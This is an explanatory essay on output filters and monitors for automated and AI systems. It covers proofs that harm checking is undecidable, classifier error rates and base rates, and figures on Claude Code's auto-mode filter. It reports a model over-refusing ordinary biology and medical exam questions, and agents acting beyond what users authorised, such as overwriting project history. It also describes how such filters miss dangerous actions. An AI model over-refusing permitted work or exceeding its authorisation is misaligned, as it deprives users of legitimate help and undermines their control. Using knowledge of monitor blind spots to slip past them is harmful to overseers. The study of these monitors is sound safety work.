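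A monitor may be able to enforce one rule but not another with the same time limit. Suppose one rule forbids anyone to log in for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this because it can block the login, even though it can't block the failure. Suppose another rule requires the system to deliver something within three time units of each request. If three units have passed without a delivery, the next tick of the clock will break the rule even if the monitor stops the system. Roughly speaking, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach would come from a step that it can block.

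No filter on a driverless car's outputs can enforce "never hit anyone", because the car can observe another driver braking or a child running into the road but can't prevent either. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works around this by restricting the car's own movements early enough and by assuming limits on what other drivers do. Similarly, no missile-warning software can enforce "always give the President ten minutes to decide", because it doesn't control when the missiles arrive.

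### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

"Do no harm" is a much harder rule to check than a limit on payments, particularly when the output is itself a program, such as code written by an AI agent. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people.

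The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If someone had a perfect harm checker, they could use it to find out whether a program *T* finishes, for any *T* that has no contact with the outside world. They would write a new program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* finishes, so the checker's verdict on it would show whether *T* finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

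*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof concerns a checker that has to handle every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that can't.

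On filters, CSER has the better argument. If a payment system accepts only an amount, an account and a date, its filter never has to judge an arbitrary program. The filter for an agent that writes code may have to, but it can refuse whatever it can't verify. *Proof-carrying code*, which Schneider describes, uses this approach. The supplier sends each program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal for whole AI systems. Engineers would build them from operations already proven acceptable and design them so that they always finish running.

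A proof about an AI system may no longer hold after the system modifies itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no program can predict in every case whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behavior no longer changes. This is another reason to put the guarantee in a small, separate filter, which needs no new proof when the model behind it changes.

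### The cost of refusing what the filter cannot clear

A code filter that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. Otherwise it would be the perfect checker that Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, 990 of them harmless, and the filter can verify that 700 are harmless. It passes those 700 and refuses the other 300, including 290 harmless ones. No harmful program gets through, but the organisation loses about 29% of the harmless programs.

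Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, accepted a major drawback of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. The filter was a trained classifier, so it could not guarantee that the outputs it passed were safe, but Anthropic gave it a safety margin by also blocking requests that were very likely harmless.

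An outside evaluation, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), recorded refusals of ordinary exam questions in anatomy, physiology and pharmacology at rates well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5% of sessions. The researchers could not tell whether the biology filter was responsible, though Anthropic's later explanation makes this likely. Anthropic's figure covers all sessions, most of which presumably involve no biology, so a filter could affect few sessions overall and still block many of a medical student's questions.

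In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional drug development.

### Harm that no single output reveals

Some harm arises only when outputs combine. If a law let any one public body deduct up to 25% of a claimant's benefit to recover debts, three bodies could each deduct 25% and leave the claimant with a quarter of the money, even though all their filters had worked correctly. During the San Francisco blackout, waiting at a dark junction was the cautious choice for each robotaxi, but together the waiting cars added to the congestion.

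If the harm comes from a running total, a filter can prevent it by keeping a record of all the relevant outputs. In the benefit example, the three bodies could share a register of deductions.

Discrimination is harder to filter out. Suppose software refuses 30% of women's claims and 20% of equally strong claims from men. Each refusal letter may give a plausible reason. Whether the software discriminated against a particular woman depends on what it would have decided if she had been a man, and it never ran that case. Schneider describes the same difficulty with rules against leaking information. Whether a program's behaviour reveals a secret depends partly on how it would have behaved if the secret had been different, so a monitor that observes one run at a time can't enforce exactly that rule.

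An output filter can enforce a stricter rule instead. The agency could keep the applicant's sex out of the data, but it would also have to remove anything that indirectly reveals the applicant's sex, such as first names or maternity leave, and might lose information it needs. Alternatively, the agency could hold back refusals and compare them in batches. In a batch of 1,000 claims from women and 1,000 from men, a difference between 300 and 200 refusals would be much too large to attribute to chance. But if the agency received 200 claims a day, some applicants would wait ten days for the comparison.

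### Harmful outputs that look harmless

For some AI models, no practical filter could separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if it examined every output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. They show that for any language model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. "Efficient" here means roughly that the filter's running time stays manageable as the task grows. The result holds even for efficient filters that use more computing time than the model.

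A filter that can't tell two kinds of output apart has to block both at about the same rate, so

catch rate ≈ false alarm rate.

If a filter that could not tell harmful outputs from harmless ones wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless outputs, it would catch only about 1% of the harmful ones. To catch 99% of the harmful outputs, it would have to block 99% of all outputs.

The theorem proves that such models can exist, but it does not show that ordinary models are like this. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They also say that a filter is trivial to build if it is easy to judge whether an output is harmful. A filter can recognise a payment above £500 whichever model ordered it, so the theorem does not rule out limits on a narrow set of actions. It is more relevant to long, open-ended outputs, such as their example of a complex business plan that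 subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

Ball and colleagues defend the use of contrived examples by noting that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial later led to real attacks. This is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will work on every possible model. But their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is too broad, because their theorem does not address how well a filter works on a particular model.

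Some filters also use information from inside the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one for Anthropic's models that combines measurements of the model's internal activity with a separate classifier. They found that the combination could be more robust than either part alone.

### When almost every output is harmless

When nobody can write a precise rule for what counts as harmful, organisations use *learned filters*, which are models trained on examples of harmful and harmless outputs. A learned filter has measured error rates rather than a proof of correctness, and its usefulness depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

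Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A million outputs include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 99 and releases one. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked outputs are harmful. With *e* now the share of outputs that are harmful, and *c* and *f* as before,

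harmful share of blocked outputs = *e* × *c* / (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*).

For half of the blocked outputs to be harmful, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Even then, a service that produced a billion outputs a year would release about 1,000 harmful ones.

The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on what the filter blocks. They waste a little computing time if a coding agent can try another approach, but they do serious harm if each one delays a family's rent payment. An agency could have people check the blocked outputs, which at fifteen minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, compared with 250,000 hours to review all one million outputs.

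Only about one in a hundred of the files the reviewers checked would then contain something harmful. People in the visual search experiment missed 30% of targets that rare. If the reviewers missed the same share, they would release about 30 of the 99 harmful outputs the filter had caught, raising the number of harmful outputs released from one to about 31.

### Published error rates

Some current filters raise far fewer false alarms than the one in that example. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged 500 exchanges per million in real traffic (0.05%), compared with 3,800 (0.38%) for an earlier version, so it raised at most 500 false alarms per million exchanges. Its catch rate is harder to state as a single number because people try to get past such filters and change their methods when an attempt fails. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

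Anthropic has published both kinds of error rate for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In its "auto mode", a learned filter approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the filter's two stages, a quick one that flags anything suspicious and a slower one that reconsiders whatever was flagged. Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

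The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The table applies these rates to a million actions, again assuming that one in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Filter | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions released | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
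| Invented example (99% and 1%) | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93 | 7 | about 85,000 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 |

On these assumptions, the second stage avoids nearly 8,000 false alarms for each extra dangerous action that it releases. This is a sensible trade if a typical dangerous action loses some work, but a poor one if it loses a hospital's records. The miss rate is also uncertain and could be from about 9% to 30%, because the test included only 52 dangerous actions.

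In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewording the filter's instructions, but every attempt so far has done more harm than good.

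Human approval stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the filter in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of its routine approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the filter blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

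The filter missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because the filter does not eliminate the risk.

A much harsher test deliberately left unclear which actions the user had authorised. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Judging by the figures, 51 of the 115 missed actions were of kinds that Claude Code treats as low-risk and allows without consulting the filter, so Schneider's requirement that every relevant step pass through the monitor was not met. The filter also missed 70% of the actions that did reach it and should have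 been blocked. The test used an older Claude model, so the current rates may be lower.

Published miss rates for this one product range from 5.7%, on artificial attempts to leak data, to 81%. To know how a filter will perform, an organisation has to test it on outputs like its own.

### When the filter's information is false

Even a correct rule enforced without error can fail when a record is wrong. If software misreads the savings figure on 0.5% of 100,000 bank statements, the filter receives 500 wrong figures.

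The agency could have a second, differently built program read every statement, and send the claim to an official whenever the two readings differ. If the second program also misreads 0.5% of statements, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the readings will differ on about 1,000 claims, which would take about 250 hours to check. Both programs would misread the same statement in only two or three cases. Comparing the readings would probably have caught the missing decimal point in Lena's case, even if nobody had foreseen that error. It would not help if both programs misread the same smudged scan, or if the statement itself was out of date.

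### Cars, benefits and missile warnings

How much a filter can promise depends on how closely an enforceable rule matches the harm, and on whether blocking an output is safe.

| Setting | A rule that a filter can enforce | Harm that the rule leaves out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Keep a gap large enough to stop in | Stopping in a dangerous place | Distances, speeds and braking limits |
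| Benefit decision | Stop no payment until a month after the letter | Wrongly refusing a new applicant | The address and the date of the letter |
| Missile warning | Show no assessment without separate satellite and radar readings | A false warning that both readings support | The readings really come by separate routes |

Output filtering comes closest to a guarantee for the car, because the harm is a collision, the rule concerns distance, and sensors can measure distance directly. But the filter can't ensure that the car will stop in a good place.

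For benefits decisions, a filter can provide guarantees about amounts and procedure. It can also delay a suspension for a month at little cost. It cannot guarantee that every decision is correct, because the agency's data may lack some of the facts that determine a claim. Blocking a wrong refusal doesn't get the applicant paid unless the filter can make a provisional payment.

A missile warning system outputs a claim about whether an attack is under way, and blocking a true warning can be as dangerous as passing a false one. If a learned filter stopped 99% of false warnings but also 1% of true ones, it would have a one in a hundred chance of suppressing the warning of a real attack. Nobody could confirm the 1% figure on real attacks, either.

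It would be safer to let every warning through and have the filter control its form. The filter could keep routine test messages from having the same format as attack warnings, a change NORAD made after the false alarms of June 1980. It could also display attack assessments only alongside the satellite and radar readings. An officer might still receive a false attack report that is correctly formatted and includes both readings.
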